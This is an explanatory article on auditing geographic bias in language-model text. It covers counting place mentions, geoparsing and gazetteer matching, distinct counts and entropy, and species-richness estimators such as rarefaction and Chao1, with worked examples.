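# Measuring geographic bias in language model text with distinct counts, normalised entropy and raw frequencies of places

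## What is geographic bias in a model's text, and what can counting places show?

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and produces new text in response to a prompt. Many prompts involve choosing a place, such as a weekend destination, a setting for a story or a country to use as an example. Geographic bias is a systematic difference in how the model's text treats those places.

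Researchers use "geographic bias" to mean at least three things. A model may name some places far more often than others (uneven mention), rate some places or the people who live in them more highly than others (uneven judgement), or get its facts right more often about some places than about others (uneven accuracy). Counting the places in a model's output measures only uneven mention.

### Mention and accuracy

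Uneven mention is easiest to see with a very short prompt. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, report that ChatGPT-4o favours Canada when asked to name one country. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, favours Japan when asked to describe people in "a specific country". They call such places defaults. No single answer is wrong, so the bias appears only when someone repeats the prompt many times and looks at all the answers together.

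*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a way closer to ordinary use. In March 2025 the researchers put 2,070 advice-seeking questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are all old models now, and kept the top five recommendations from each answer. On travel destinations, all three models recommended the United States more than any other country. It appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's answers and about a third of the others'. For weekend getaways, GPT-4o's ten most recommended cities were nine American ones and Barcelona, and Gemini's ten were all American. DeepSeek leaned towards Europe, with Paris in 51% of its answers. The questions were in English and came without any user history, so part of the American tilt may be a guess about where the user lives. That guess would still be a bias for a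 user in Sweden, where the researchers were based.

Measuring uneven accuracy takes a different kind of test, because the auditor needs correct answers to compare with the model's. The usual reference is WorldBench, a 2024 test built on World Bank statistics. Liu and colleagues report that the 20 models tested had error rates 1.5 times higher for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America.

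Later results are less clear-cut. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in various situations. They compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. All four models' estimates were closer to the survey results for more developed societies. But those societies also tended to have more typical norms and more widely spread ratings, and most of the link between development and accuracy disappeared after the researchers adjusted for these two properties.

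The gap can also favour Africa. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asked four models for national statistics on AI publications, patents, laws and similar matters. The models gave correct figures for African countries 35% of the time and for European countries 24% of the time. Hung attributes this to the test and offers two explanations. The first is that counting a figure as correct when it falls within 10% of the true value favours countries with small numbers. This is hard to accept, since 10% is the same proportion at any size. The second, more convincing explanation is that the hardest statistics, such as the computing power behind a country's AI models, exist for only a few countries, most of them rich. Even that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Africa kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment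 for theme. Still, which regions score higher clearly depends on which facts the auditor asks for.

Counting mentions would not reveal any of this, because a model could name Chad as often as France and be wrong about Chad every time.

### An audit of judgement

To study uneven judgement, auditors have to get the model to compare places or rate them. Kerche, Zook and Graham did this in *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), with 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT between March and May 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, after a trial in which it differed from the larger GPT-4o in only 3% of choices.

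The researchers wrote 311 comparisons, all in the form "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and separately instructed the model to reply with only one of the two names. Some of the questions could almost be answered by looking up the facts, such as which country has the fastest-growing tech sector. Others are insults, such as which has smellier people. Besides countries, the audit covered American and Brazilian states, American and British cities, and neighbourhoods of London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

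The country list had 197 entries. The program compared each country with every other in both orders, because in pilot tests the model always picked the first name on some questions. Each question therefore took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries. A country gained a point for each rival it beat in both orders, lost a point for each rival that beat it in both, and got nothing where the two answers conflicted. Scores could range from −196 to 196. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for questions about personal traits, such as stupidity and ugliness, and least common for questions about whole societies, such as safety or political stability.

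The main result in the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* is that ChatGPT tended to pick richer regions (the United States, Western Europe, parts of East Asia) as better, smarter, happier or more innovative. It tended to put much of Africa and the Middle East last, along with some parts of Latin America and Asia. When asked where people are smarter, ChatGPT placed every high-income country in the top group. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries it ranked above the middle, and it ranked Chad last. The rankings did not always follow wealth. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Nigeria scored high for music.

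These rankings have two limitations. Kerche and colleagues identified the pattern by looking at their maps and did not correlate the scores with income or any other statistic, so the link with wealth is an interpretation, though a fairly obvious one. They also ran the model with almost no randomness, a setting in which even a slight tendency toward one answer produces that answer nearly every time, just as a strong one would. The scores therefore give an order but little information about the size of the gaps.

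Suppose an auditor had only counted the country names in ChatGPT's replies. Each country appeared in exactly 392 prompts per question, so the researchers, not the model, decided which countries came up for consideration. A total across all the questions would also combine wins with opposite meanings. ChatGPT ranked France first for bread and North Korea first for stinginess, and the total would count both sets of wins as mentions, without showing what the model named each country for.

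Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, measured mention and portrayal in the same texts. They had five models write stories about people from towns and cities around the world. Stories set in North America named about twice as many locations as stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa, a difference that a count can show. But 47% of the Sub-Saharan stories depicted hardship, against 20% of the North American ones. Counting places can't show this, so the researchers used GPT-4 to label the emotions in the stories.

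Newer models still judge places unevenly, and can do so even when their factual knowledge is good. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested six "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Given the names of 2,000 locations, the models ranked them by temperature and rainfall, and these rankings correlated with the measured values at around 0.9. They rated the same locations lower for intelligence, morality, work ethic, likability and attractiveness where infant mortality, the study's stand-in for poverty, was higher.

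One of the six, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, looked almost unbiased on intelligence because its bias score was close to zero. The score is mainly the product of how closely the ratings follow infant mortality and how widely they spread. Luna rated nearly every place about 5.0 on a scale that runs to 9.9, so the spread was tiny and so was the score. The small differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. Wongso and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with the correlation between ratings and infant mortality. The same advice applies to measures of place mentions, which also summarise fuller data.

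### What a count of places records

To measure how often a model mentions different places, an auditor first collects many responses, each a complete output to one prompt. A response may name several places or none. Each occurrence of a place name that the auditor has matched to a real location is a place mention. The raw frequency table lists every place with its number of mentions, and every figure below is calculated from it.

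The distinct count, written *S*, is the number of different places that appear in the table at least once. It measures breadth. A place adds one to *S* whether it appears in the model's text once or sixty times.

A place's share is the number of times it is mentioned divided by the total number of place mentions. If 62 of 100 place mentions are of the United States, its share is 0.62. Evenness is how equally the mentions are spread across places. It is perfect when every place has the same share, and low when one place has most of the mentions. The common measure of evenness is normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1.

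Breadth and evenness can both be very low at once. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), Liu, Janowicz and Karimi found that 97% of GPT Image 1's images of Vienna showed St. Stephen's Cathedral, and the only other landmark they found was the Karlskirche. That is a distinct count of two, with a very uneven split. Breadth can also be high while evenness is low, since a model may name many places but still give most of its mentions to one.

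Ecologists have long described the diversity of species in terms of richness and evenness. In a meadow, richness is the number of plant species, and evenness is how equally the individual plants are divided among them. Two meadows with ten species each are equally rich, but one is much less even if nine out of ten of its plants are the same grass. In 1973 the ecologist M. O. Hill connected richness and evenness through a single family of diversity measures, now called Hill numbers.

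Liu, Janowicz and several co-authors applied these measures to AI text in *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025). They treated each place as a species and each mention of it as an individual plant or animal. They found that certain places dominated the models' text out of proportion to their real-world prominence, and that less advanced models could produce more geographically varied text than the best models of the time.

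The analogy with ecology works well for the arithmetic but is weaker in two other respects. A meadow contains a definite set of plants whether or not anybody surveys it, whereas the places a model mentions depend on the prompt and on how much randomness the user allows. The second difference matters more for bias. Richness and evenness take no account of which species are present, so both would stay the same if every oak in a wood were replaced with a palm tree, but people who ask about geographic bias usually care a good deal about which places the model named.

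### Three invented models

Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer the same set of prompts, and each produces 100 country mentions.

| Model | Country mentions | Distinct count | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States 20, United Kingdom 20, France 20, Japan 20, Canada 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| B | United States 62, nineteen other countries 2 each | 20 | 0.62 |
| C | Nigeria 20, Brazil 20, India 20, Indonesia 20, Egypt 20 | 5 | 0.20 |

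Which of them is the most biased?

B names four times as many countries as either A or C, so it does best if the worry is that models know only a handful of countries. But it names the United States more often than all its other countries combined, while A and C name each of their countries equally often, so B is the worst of the three if the worry is that one country dominates.

A reader in Lagos would probably object to A first, because its five countries all belong to the G7, a group of large rich democracies, and it never mentions Africa or Latin America. C never mentions Europe or North America. Yet A and C have the same distinct count and the same evenness, and any measure that uses only the sizes of the shares gives them the same value. Deciding which is further from fair requires a standard that the counts don't provide, such as equal shares for all countries or shares in proportion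 to population.

The table also doesn't show what the models wrote about each place. C's twenty mentions of Nigeria could all be recommendations or all be warnings, and A's statements about Japan could be false.

Even B's 62 mentions of the United States are hard to judge without seeing the prompts. That may be too few if users in Ohio asked where to spend a weekend, but it is a lot if the prompts asked for the name of any country.

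## How is a model's text turned into a table of place counts?

After choosing a prompt, the auditor has to decide how many responses to collect, how to find the place names in them, which real location each name refers to, whether to count cities, countries or regions, and what to do when a response repeats a place or names none. Two careful auditors can make different choices and so get different tables from the same model.

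*Using LLMs for News* (2026), a small audit of news answers by BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues, followed most of these steps. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity the prompt "Give me todays news". They simulated users in 18 countries with VPNs, which make a computer appear to be in another country. Three rounds a day for six days in February 2026 gave 18 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 972 responses. The researchers found the place names with spaCy, a software library for analysing text, and counted the countries. The United States dominated the counts wherever the simulated user was.

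They also calculated the average distance between the user and the places in each answer, scaled so that 0 meant entirely local news and 1 the widest possible view. France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63. Geography probably explains much of the gap. London, Berlin and Rome are all within about 1,200 kilometres of Paris, so an answer to a French user can score low even if none of the news is French, while almost everything is far from Buenos Aires. The country counts don't have this problem, but they depend on every other choice in the process.

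### Choosing prompts and collecting responses

The narrowest prompt is something like "Name one country". Each response contains one place mention and needs almost no interpretation. Repeating the prompt is a good way to find a model's default answer, such as Canada for ChatGPT-4o, but gives little information about which countries come second or third.

Asking for a list of ten countries brings out countries that a one-country prompt can miss. But if no list repeats a country, no country can have more than a tenth of the mentions, and this ceiling raises the normalised entropy. Suppose a model puts Canada first in all of 100 lists. Canada then has 100 of 1,000 mentions, a share of 0.10, although the same model might have answered "Canada" every time to the one-country prompt. An auditor who uses lists should therefore record each place's position in the list as well as its count. The auditor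 should also keep the two kinds of prompt in separate tables, because in a pooled table each list would have ten times the weight of a single answer.

Open prompts, such as requests for a story or the news, are closer to how people use models, but their results are messier because one response may contain thirty place names and the next none.

Whatever the prompt, the auditor needs many responses, each from a fresh conversation. Earlier answers in a conversation are part of the model's input, so the model may avoid repeating itself and look more varied than it is. BhanuSree and colleagues opened a new private browser window for every prompt. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending five versions of "Write a story" 1,000 times each to four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI.

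Answers from separate sessions may still not be independent evidence. Three search-based systems that look up the news on the same morning will find many of the same headlines. To learn which countries these systems usually favour, 972 answers spread over a year would be far more useful than 972 from six days, and BhanuSree and colleagues acknowledge that the six-day period may have affected their results. The auditor should also record the temperature (the setting for randomness) and any information about the user's location that reaches the model.

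### Finding the place names

The simplest method is exact string matching, in which a program searches the text for every name on a list. It finds "France" but misses "French", "Parisian", misspellings and any variant that isn't on the list. It also counts place names that refer to something else, such as a character called Paris or the British supermarket chain Iceland.

Place names often refer to something other than a physical location. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation*, Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier (2018) classified 2,720 place names in 200 news articles. They called a name literal if it referred to a physical location, as in "harvests in Australia", and associative if it referred to something connected with a place. They found that 53.5% were literal. The associative names included governments and sports teams ("Mexico changed the law"), inhabitants ("a Jamaican on the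 bus"), languages, and goods such as Spanish ham. They also counted adjectives and names inside longer names, such as "US Supreme Court", so a narrower definition of a place name would give a lower associative proportion.

Whether an auditor should count associative names depends on the question. They are mostly noise in a study of travel advice, since a "Parisian café" may be in Tokyo, but they are worth counting in a study of which cultures a model draws on. Counting them can change a country's share of mentions. Suppose that model B, which names the United States in 62 of 100 country mentions, also uses "American" 20 times and no other such adjective. Including the adjectives gives the United States 82 of 120 mentions and raises its share from 0.62 to 0.68.

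Most audits use named-entity recognition instead of a fixed list. Named-entity recognition programs label names in a text as people, organisations, places and so on, partly from the surrounding words, so in theory they can distinguish the city of Paris from a person called Paris. In 2018 Gritta and colleagues tried six such programs on a sentence about a person called Milan, and five labelled Milan as a place. SpaCy also labelled "Iraqi" in "the Iraqi border" as a nationality, so a table built only from its place labels would miss that reference to Iraq.

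Errors like these matter more because they are more frequent in some places than in others. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Geoparsing*, tested an older version of spaCy on place names in tweets and mapped its performance. Most areas with good recognition were in the United States, the United Kingdom and Malaysia. Recognition was poor in several South American countries, parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and some parts of the United States and the United Kingdom.

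*Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) compared extraction methods on 467 English-language documents. The table below shows two of the methods, a standard spaCy model and GPT-5. A "missed" place is a literal place name that the method failed to find. A "false find" is a name that the method wrongly labelled as a literal place name. False finds are given as a percentage of all the names the method found.

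| Income level of the country | Missed by spaCy | Missed by GPT-5 | False finds, spaCy | False finds, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 1% | 14% | 18% |
| Lower-middle | 26% | 2% | 14% | 23% |
| Upper-middle | 21% | 1% | 15% | 17% |
| High | 7% | 2% | 61% | 50% |

At these rates, spaCy would make a balanced text look biased towards high-income countries. If a text mentioned places in low-income countries 50 times and places in high-income countries 50 times, spaCy would find 37 of the first and about 46 of the second, so the low-income share would be roughly 45% instead of 50%. False positives would raise the high-income share further.

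The false-find rates for high-income countries probably exaggerate the problem for other kinds of text. Under 2% of the places in these crisis documents were in Europe, so a fairly small number of European institutions wrongly labelled as places made up most of the European finds. The rate should be much lower in travel advice full of real European cities. GPT-5's low miss rate is also probably a slight underestimate, because the human annotators built their answer key by correcting an older one against the output of GPT-4o and then of a stronger spaCy model. A place that all of these overlooked would not be counted as a miss.

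Even so, a good language model looks like the better tool here. The stronger spaCy model came close, missing 5% of places in low-income countries and 2% in high-income ones, so readers learn very little from a methods section that mentions spaCy without naming the exact model. BhanuSree and colleagues don't name theirs. Some of their news answers were also in the local language despite the English prompt, and an English spaCy model would be unreliable on an answer in Korean.

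A language model that extracts names can make mistakes, including returning names that don't occur in the text. Hamilton and Mimno guarded against this by requiring the model to copy words exactly from each story and then checking that the story contained them.

### Matching each name to a location

To link a name in the text, such as "Rome", to a specific place, such as Rome, Italy, the auditor looks it up in a gazetteer, a list of known places with their names and locations, and chooses among the entries that match.

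Several places often share a name. For *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) built a gazetteer of 51,249 place names from public data, of which 8,745 (17.1%) belonged to more than one place. Among the countries with the most names, the United States had the highest share of names that recurred within the country, at 1,779 of 3,200 (55.6%). Such repeats are a serious problem for a table of cities but harmless for a table of countries, since a mention of any American Springfield adds one to the United States. Names that two countries share, such as Sydney in Australia and Canada, can distort both tables.

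The 17.1% applies to this gazetteer, which stops at roughly the level of cities and districts. GeoNames, which many researchers use, has about 25 million names. It covers far more small places, but the extra entries also create more chances of a wrong match. Cafferata and colleagues found that an older rule-based program placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao, a city in the Philippines, apparently because GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for Davao. The same program matched "Dar-fur", a spelling of Darfur in Sudan, to Dar es Salaam in Tanzania.

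When several entries fit, a common rule is to take the place with the largest population. Gritta and colleagues recommend this rule as a baseline for testing other methods because it beats many of them. But Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it is unfair to smaller places, and in an audit of geographic bias that unfairness becomes part of the result. If a model recommends Rome in Italy, Rome in Georgia and Rome in New York State once each, the rule counts three mentions of Italy's capital. The distinct count for cities falls from three to one, and the model appears to recommend only the Rome in Italy.

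In a table of countries, the same population rule can hide a bias towards the United States. *Who Gets Named* (2026) tested a model with web search on requests for local businesses in European cities. When asked for the best car dealers in Warsaw, the model returned some in Warsaw, Indiana. Of the 296 websites the study checked behind the answers, 44 belonged to local businesses in American places with the same name as the city in the prompt, including Amsterdam, New York, and Dublin, Ohio. An auditor who saw only "Warsaw" in the text and applied the population rule would count the Indiana dealers as Polish.

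Automatic checks did not help much in that study. A first pass flagged 27 sites as suspicious based on the name and ending of their web addresses, but an examination of the remaining sites found another 55 American ones.

Using the context works better. Cafferata and colleagues gave a language model the surrounding text and let it search GeoNames before choosing an entry. On a sample of 969 place names, 91% of its matches were in the right country, compared with 82% for the rule-based program. When matches more than 161 kilometres off were counted as wrong, the language model's error rate was 7% for high-income countries and 25% for low-income ones, compared with 65% and 30% for the rule-based program. The language model made fewer errors in both groups but, unlike the rule-based program, did worse on low-income countries than on high-income ones.

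Horde-Vo and colleagues improved matching by narrowing the search in stages, from continent to country to province to city. With one of the text-comparison models they tested, this raised the proportion of matches in the right country from 26% to 84% on a set of news articles about disease outbreaks. Narrowing the search did not reliably help with the exact location. An auditor can therefore trust a table of countries more than a table of cities made from the same text.

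A single ambiguous name can change both the distinct count and the largest share. Suppose one of the nineteen countries that model B names twice is Georgia. If both mentions actually refer to the American state, the United States has 64 mentions instead of 62, and B's distinct count falls from 20 to 19. It is therefore worth checking the most frequent ambiguous names by hand, and marking a name "unresolved" when the text doesn't show which place it refers to.

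### Choosing the unit

The auditor next decides what counts as one place, such as a city or a country. In the audit by Rienecker and colleagues, the ten cities that Gemini recommended most often for weekend getaways were all American. A table of only those recommendations has a distinct count of ten if each city counts as a place, and one if each country does. Merging cities into countries also changes the entropy.

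Results change with the size of the areas and with where their borders run, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Model C shows the effect of borders. It names Nigeria, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Egypt 20 times each. Grouped by continent, these mentions total 40 for Africa, 40 for Asia and 20 for South America, so the distinct count is three. If the auditor uses a scheme that treats the Middle East and North Africa as a separate region, Egypt moves out of Africa and the distinct count becomes four.

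Even "country" and "city" need definitions. Horde-Vo and colleagues' gazetteer has 263 countries, because its source data can treat overseas territories as countries, whereas Kerche and colleagues used a list of 197. The "cities" in Horde-Vo and colleagues' gazetteer are départements in France and local government areas in Australia. These labels caused no problems in a study of matching methods, but an audit that used them unchecked would compare units of very different sizes.

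The safest approach is to store each mention at the finest level the text supports, along with its country and region, so that the auditor can produce tables of cities, countries and regions. A mention of "France" can't go into the table of cities, though, and assigning it to Paris would add a mention the model never made.

### Counting mentions or responses

Suppose a model writes ten stories. One is set in Paris and names it ten times, while the other nine each name a different city once. If the auditor counts every mention, Paris gets 10 of 19, a share of 0.53. If the auditor counts each place only once per response, Paris gets 1 of 10, the same as every other city. The distinct count is ten with both methods.

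Counting mentions measures how much of the text concerns a place, while counting responses measures how many answers include it. Counting responses is usually better for auditing recommendations, since a travel answer that repeats "Paris" in every paragraph is still one recommendation of Paris.

Counting every mention of a name instead of the number of stories that contain it can reverse a ranking. In Hamilton and Mimno's collection, a character called Elias appeared in 5,294 stories and one called Mara in only 3,345. But the name Mara occurred 5,200 times per million words and Elias 2,428 times. With 12.8 million words in total, that is an average of about 20 uses of "Mara" in each story that contains the name, and about 6 of "Elias". The same could happen with cities if some stories kept repeating the name of their setting.

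Suppose model B's 62 mentions of the United States come from 31 responses with two mentions each, and every mention of another country comes from a different response. Counting each country at most once per response gives 31 for the United States and 38 for the other countries combined. The largest share falls from 0.62 to 0.45, and the distinct count stays at 20. Publishing both columns takes almost no extra work and lets readers see whether a few repetitive responses produced the result.

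Nested names also need a rule. "Rosario in Santa Fe province" could count as one place or two, and "Paris, France" could add one or two mentions to France's total. For a table of countries, adding one mention is more sensible, because the second name only helps to identify the first.

### Responses without a named place

Some responses add no counts to the table, for different reasons. The invented examples below all respond to a request for a weekend destination.

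| Response | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| "Go to Rome. Rome is lovely in spring." | Rome, Italy: two mentions, one response |
| "Find a quiet village by the sea." | No named place |
| "I can't recommend a destination." | Refusal |
| "Try Port Amsel, on the Baltic coast." | Name not found in the gazetteer |

If the auditor drops the last three, the shares describe only the answers that named a real place. Suppose model A gives 100 answers that name five countries 20 times each, while model B names the same countries 8 times each and refuses 60 times. Both have a distinct count of five and equal shares of 0.20, but a user of model B would usually get no country. The auditor should therefore report the number of responses, refusals and answers without a place next to the frequency table. BhanuSree and colleagues don't say how they handled news answers that named no place, for which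 an average distance can't be calculated.

Invented places must be separated from real places that the gazetteer lacks. Horde-Vo and colleagues note that gazetteers lack many historical, informal and foreign-language names, so a failed match is only a reason to check whether the place exists. The opposite error, counting an invented place as a real one, is easier to overlook. A matching rule that always picks the closest entry in the gazetteer would turn "Port Amsel" into some existing port. A made-up town called Springfield would match even without that rule, because real towns share the name.

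Stories are the hardest texts to process because many of their settings have no name, so Hamilton and Mimno asked another model to extract settings of any kind and return an empty list if a story had none. They found a location in 19,864 of the 20,000 stories. The word "lighthouse" occurred in 51.2% of all stories, and its frequency per million words was roughly 550 times that in a collection of contemporary English novels. The next most common locations were "village" and "attic".

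All three are common nouns. A gazetteer can list a named lighthouse, but a count of place names will never include "the lighthouse at the edge of the world", where one of the stories is set. Half of a model's characters could be in lighthouses and its table of place names could still be varied, because the table would be built from the minority of stories that mention a real city.

A story's setting can also suggest a country without naming a place. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini filled its Norwegian stories with mountains and fjords, and its Israeli and Palestinian ones with olive trees. An auditor who wants to measure these clichés can count them in a second table of settings. Counting fjords as mentions of Norway would be a mistake, since Chile and New Zealand also have them.

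## What does the number of distinct places tell, and why does it grow with the sample?

The distinct count *S* is the number of rows in the raw frequency table, so it is easy to understand and check. It is also highly sensitive to rare places. If model A named Chad once in its next 100 mentions, Chad's share of all 200 mentions would be only 0.005, but *S* would rise from 5 to 6. This makes *S* a good first measure for an auditor who worries that a model leaves out whole countries.

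However, *S* does not reflect how often each country appears. A model whose output mentioned the United States 81 times and nineteen other countries once each would have the same count as B. Invented places also raise *S* if the matching step doesn't filter them out, so a model that made up a new village in every story could have a very high *S*. *S* also depends on how much text the auditor collects. As the sample grows, a country's share of mentions stabilises, but *S* never falls and usually keeps rising.

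### Why more mentions bring more places

Suppose each mention is an independent draw, in which place *i* comes up with probability *p*ᵢ. One draw misses the place with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, and *n* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The place therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all places gives the expected distinct count:

expected *S* = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

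In 25 draws from model B, the United States, with a probability of 0.62, is practically certain to appear, so it contributes 1 to the expected count of distinct countries. Each of the nineteen other countries has a probability of 0.02, so its chance of appearing at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵ = 0.397. The expected count is 1 + 19 × 0.397 = 8.5.

| Mentions | Expected *S*, model A | Expected *S*, model B | Chance that B's next mention is a new country |
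|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 23% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 5% |
| 400 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 0.01% |

B's count rises from 2.8 to 20 as the sample grows, even though its probabilities are the same in every row. With five mentions each, A looks slightly broader than B on average. With ten they tie, although B uses four times as many countries.

The last column is the slope of B's curve, Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, which adds up the chances that the first *n* draws miss a place and the next one hits it. Grabchak, Marcon and colleagues (2017), in *The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity*, use this probability as a diversity measure. The slope falls slowly as *n* grows when a model has many rare places. A place with a probability of 0.001 has an even chance of appearing in about 700 draws.

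Real mentions are not quite independent. A list of ten countries normally contains no repeats, so *S* grows faster at first than the formula predicts, while a story that names Paris ten times adds ten mentions and at most one new place. The auditor also doesn't know the true probabilities, and using the sample's own shares instead makes the prediction too low, because every place the sample missed gets a probability of zero. For example, B's invented table has 20 countries in 100 mentions, but its shares predict only 17.5.

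### Making samples comparable

One remedy is to collect equal samples, counted either in answers or in mentions. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, put 50 buying questions to six AI systems 15 times each and counted the companies in the answers. Mistral Large named a median of 31 companies per question and Perplexity's Sonar named 8, but Mistral's answers were about six times as long. Taking 15 answers from each system is a fair way to compare how many names a user will see, but a poor way to compare how readily the systems repeat themselves, which should be done with equal numbers of mentions.

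If the samples are already unequal, the auditor can reduce the larger one to the size of the smaller, which ecologists call rarefaction. With 100 mentions from B and 25 from A, the auditor draws 25 of B's mentions at random, counts the countries, and averages the count over many such draws. An exact formula also gives this average. A country with two of the 100 mentions is absent from the 25 with probability (75/100) × (74/99) = 0.561, so the expected count is 1 + 19 × 0.439 = 9.3. This is slightly above the 8.5 in the table because rarefaction draws mentions without replacement, which makes repeated countries less likely.

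When responses contain several places, it is better to draw whole responses than individual names, because the names in one list depend on each other. Żatuchin did this with the 15 answers to each question. Ten answers contained a median of 93% to 95% of the companies found across all 15, depending on the system, but a sixteenth answer would have added to that total. For five of the six systems, at least 43 of the 50 questions still had a company that appeared in only one answer. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells such audits, warns against reading the figure as a percentage of everything a system could recommend.

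Comparing samples of equal size still puts the broader model at a disadvantage, because 25 mentions include practically all of A's countries but fewer than half of B's. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) describes a second form of rarefaction, which compares samples at equal coverage. Coverage is the share of a model's long-run mentions that go to places already in the table. Model A reaches a coverage of about 0.95 after 13 mentions, with 4.7 countries on average. Model B needs 100 mentions to reach the same coverage, with 17.5 countries on average. The ratio between these two counts is much closer to the true ratio of four to one than the ratio at 25 mentions each.

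### Estimating what the sample missed

An auditor can estimate coverage without knowing everything the model might say. Write *f*₁ for the number of places seen exactly once and *f*₂ for the number seen exactly twice. The estimate is

coverage ≈ 1 − *f*₁/*n*

Alan Turing developed the theory behind this estimate during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we pick one of the *n* mentions at random and imagine that it came last, the probability that it is the only mention of its place is *f*₁/*n*. In that case, the place would not have appeared in the other *n* − 1 mentions. So *f*₁/*n* is a good guess at the chance that the next mention will be of a new place.

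A sample with *n* = 100, *S* = 30, *f*₁ = 15 and *f*₂ = 5 has an estimated coverage of 1 − 15/100 = 0.85, so about 15% of further mentions should be of countries that aren't in the table yet.

This estimate is rough for a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that it falls within 0.52 of the truth with 95% probability at *n* = 100, but a margin that wide is almost useless for a number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 mentions, the margin is still 0.05. However, the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, and the usual error is much smaller.

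A coverage of 0.85 doesn't mean that the sample has found 85% of the countries, because the missing ones are rare and there may be many of them. The most common estimate of the total is Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced:

Chao1 = *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

In the example this is 30 + 225/10 = 52.5. (An exact version multiplies the second term by (*n* − 1)/*n* and gives 52.3.) So the sample contains at most about 57% of the countries.

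Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, explain where the second term comes from. If every place has the same expected number of mentions, λ, then under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the number of places seen once should be λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. Here 15 places were seen once and 5 were seen twice, so 5 = λ/2 × 15 and λ is 2/3. The number never seen is then 15 ÷ (2/3) = 22.5.

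In reality, some places are much rarer than others, and the sample tends to miss the rarest. It therefore misses more places than the calculation implies, so Chao1 is a lower bound. Schmitz and Rahmann tested many such estimators and found that the simple ones based on *f*₁ tended to come out too low when the sample was small and the population was uneven, and the places named by a language model with strong defaults are a very uneven population.

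The bound is also uncertain. The usual 95% interval around 52.5 runs from about 36 to 109. In *Estimating the Richness of a Population*, Eren, Chao and colleagues (2012) describe a similar case in archaeology, where one site yielded 97 stone tools of some thirty kinds. The interval reached 111 kinds, although their classification allowed only 108. They derived a version that takes the maximum into account, which gave 39 to 96. The number of countries also has a maximum, so an auditor of country mentions should use this version.

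Chao1 can also make a sample look complete when it clearly isn't. If *f*₂ is zero, the second term becomes *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, which is zero when only one place was seen once. This happened for twelve of Sonar's 50 questions in Żatuchin's audit, which used the equivalent formula for whole responses.

Allowing for unseen items can change which model looks broader. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked several models to name mathematical theorems, 20 at a time, in 30,000 queries per model. They removed names they couldn't verify and merged different names for the same theorem. GPT-3.5 Turbo had named 868 theorems and GPT-4o 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, which reverses the order. However, these estimates predict how many theorems each model would name in a hundred times as many queries, and Chiu and Chao advise extrapolating a species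 count to no more than two or three times the size of the smallest sample. The reversal may therefore not be real, but it does show that a lead in the observed count may mean little.

### Mistakes among the places seen once

Both estimates depend heavily on *f*₁, which errors tend to inflate. A misread name or an invented village rarely appears twice in the same form, so it is usually counted as a place seen once.

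If five of the fifteen countries seen once in the example are invented, removing them leaves *n* = 95, *S* = 25 and *f*₁ = 10. Coverage rises from 0.85 to 0.89, and Chao1 drops to 25 + 100/10 = 35. The five invented countries had added 5 to the distinct count and 17.5 to Chao1.

Biologists have this problem on a larger scale, because errors in reading DNA look like new species. In a sample of viruses from pig faeces, Chiu and Chao had 9,988 sequences of 8,833 apparent types, of which 8,025 appeared once. Chao1 estimated the total number of types at 62,057. When they replaced *f*₁, the number of types seen once, with an estimate based on the types seen two, three and four times, the total fell to 10,261.

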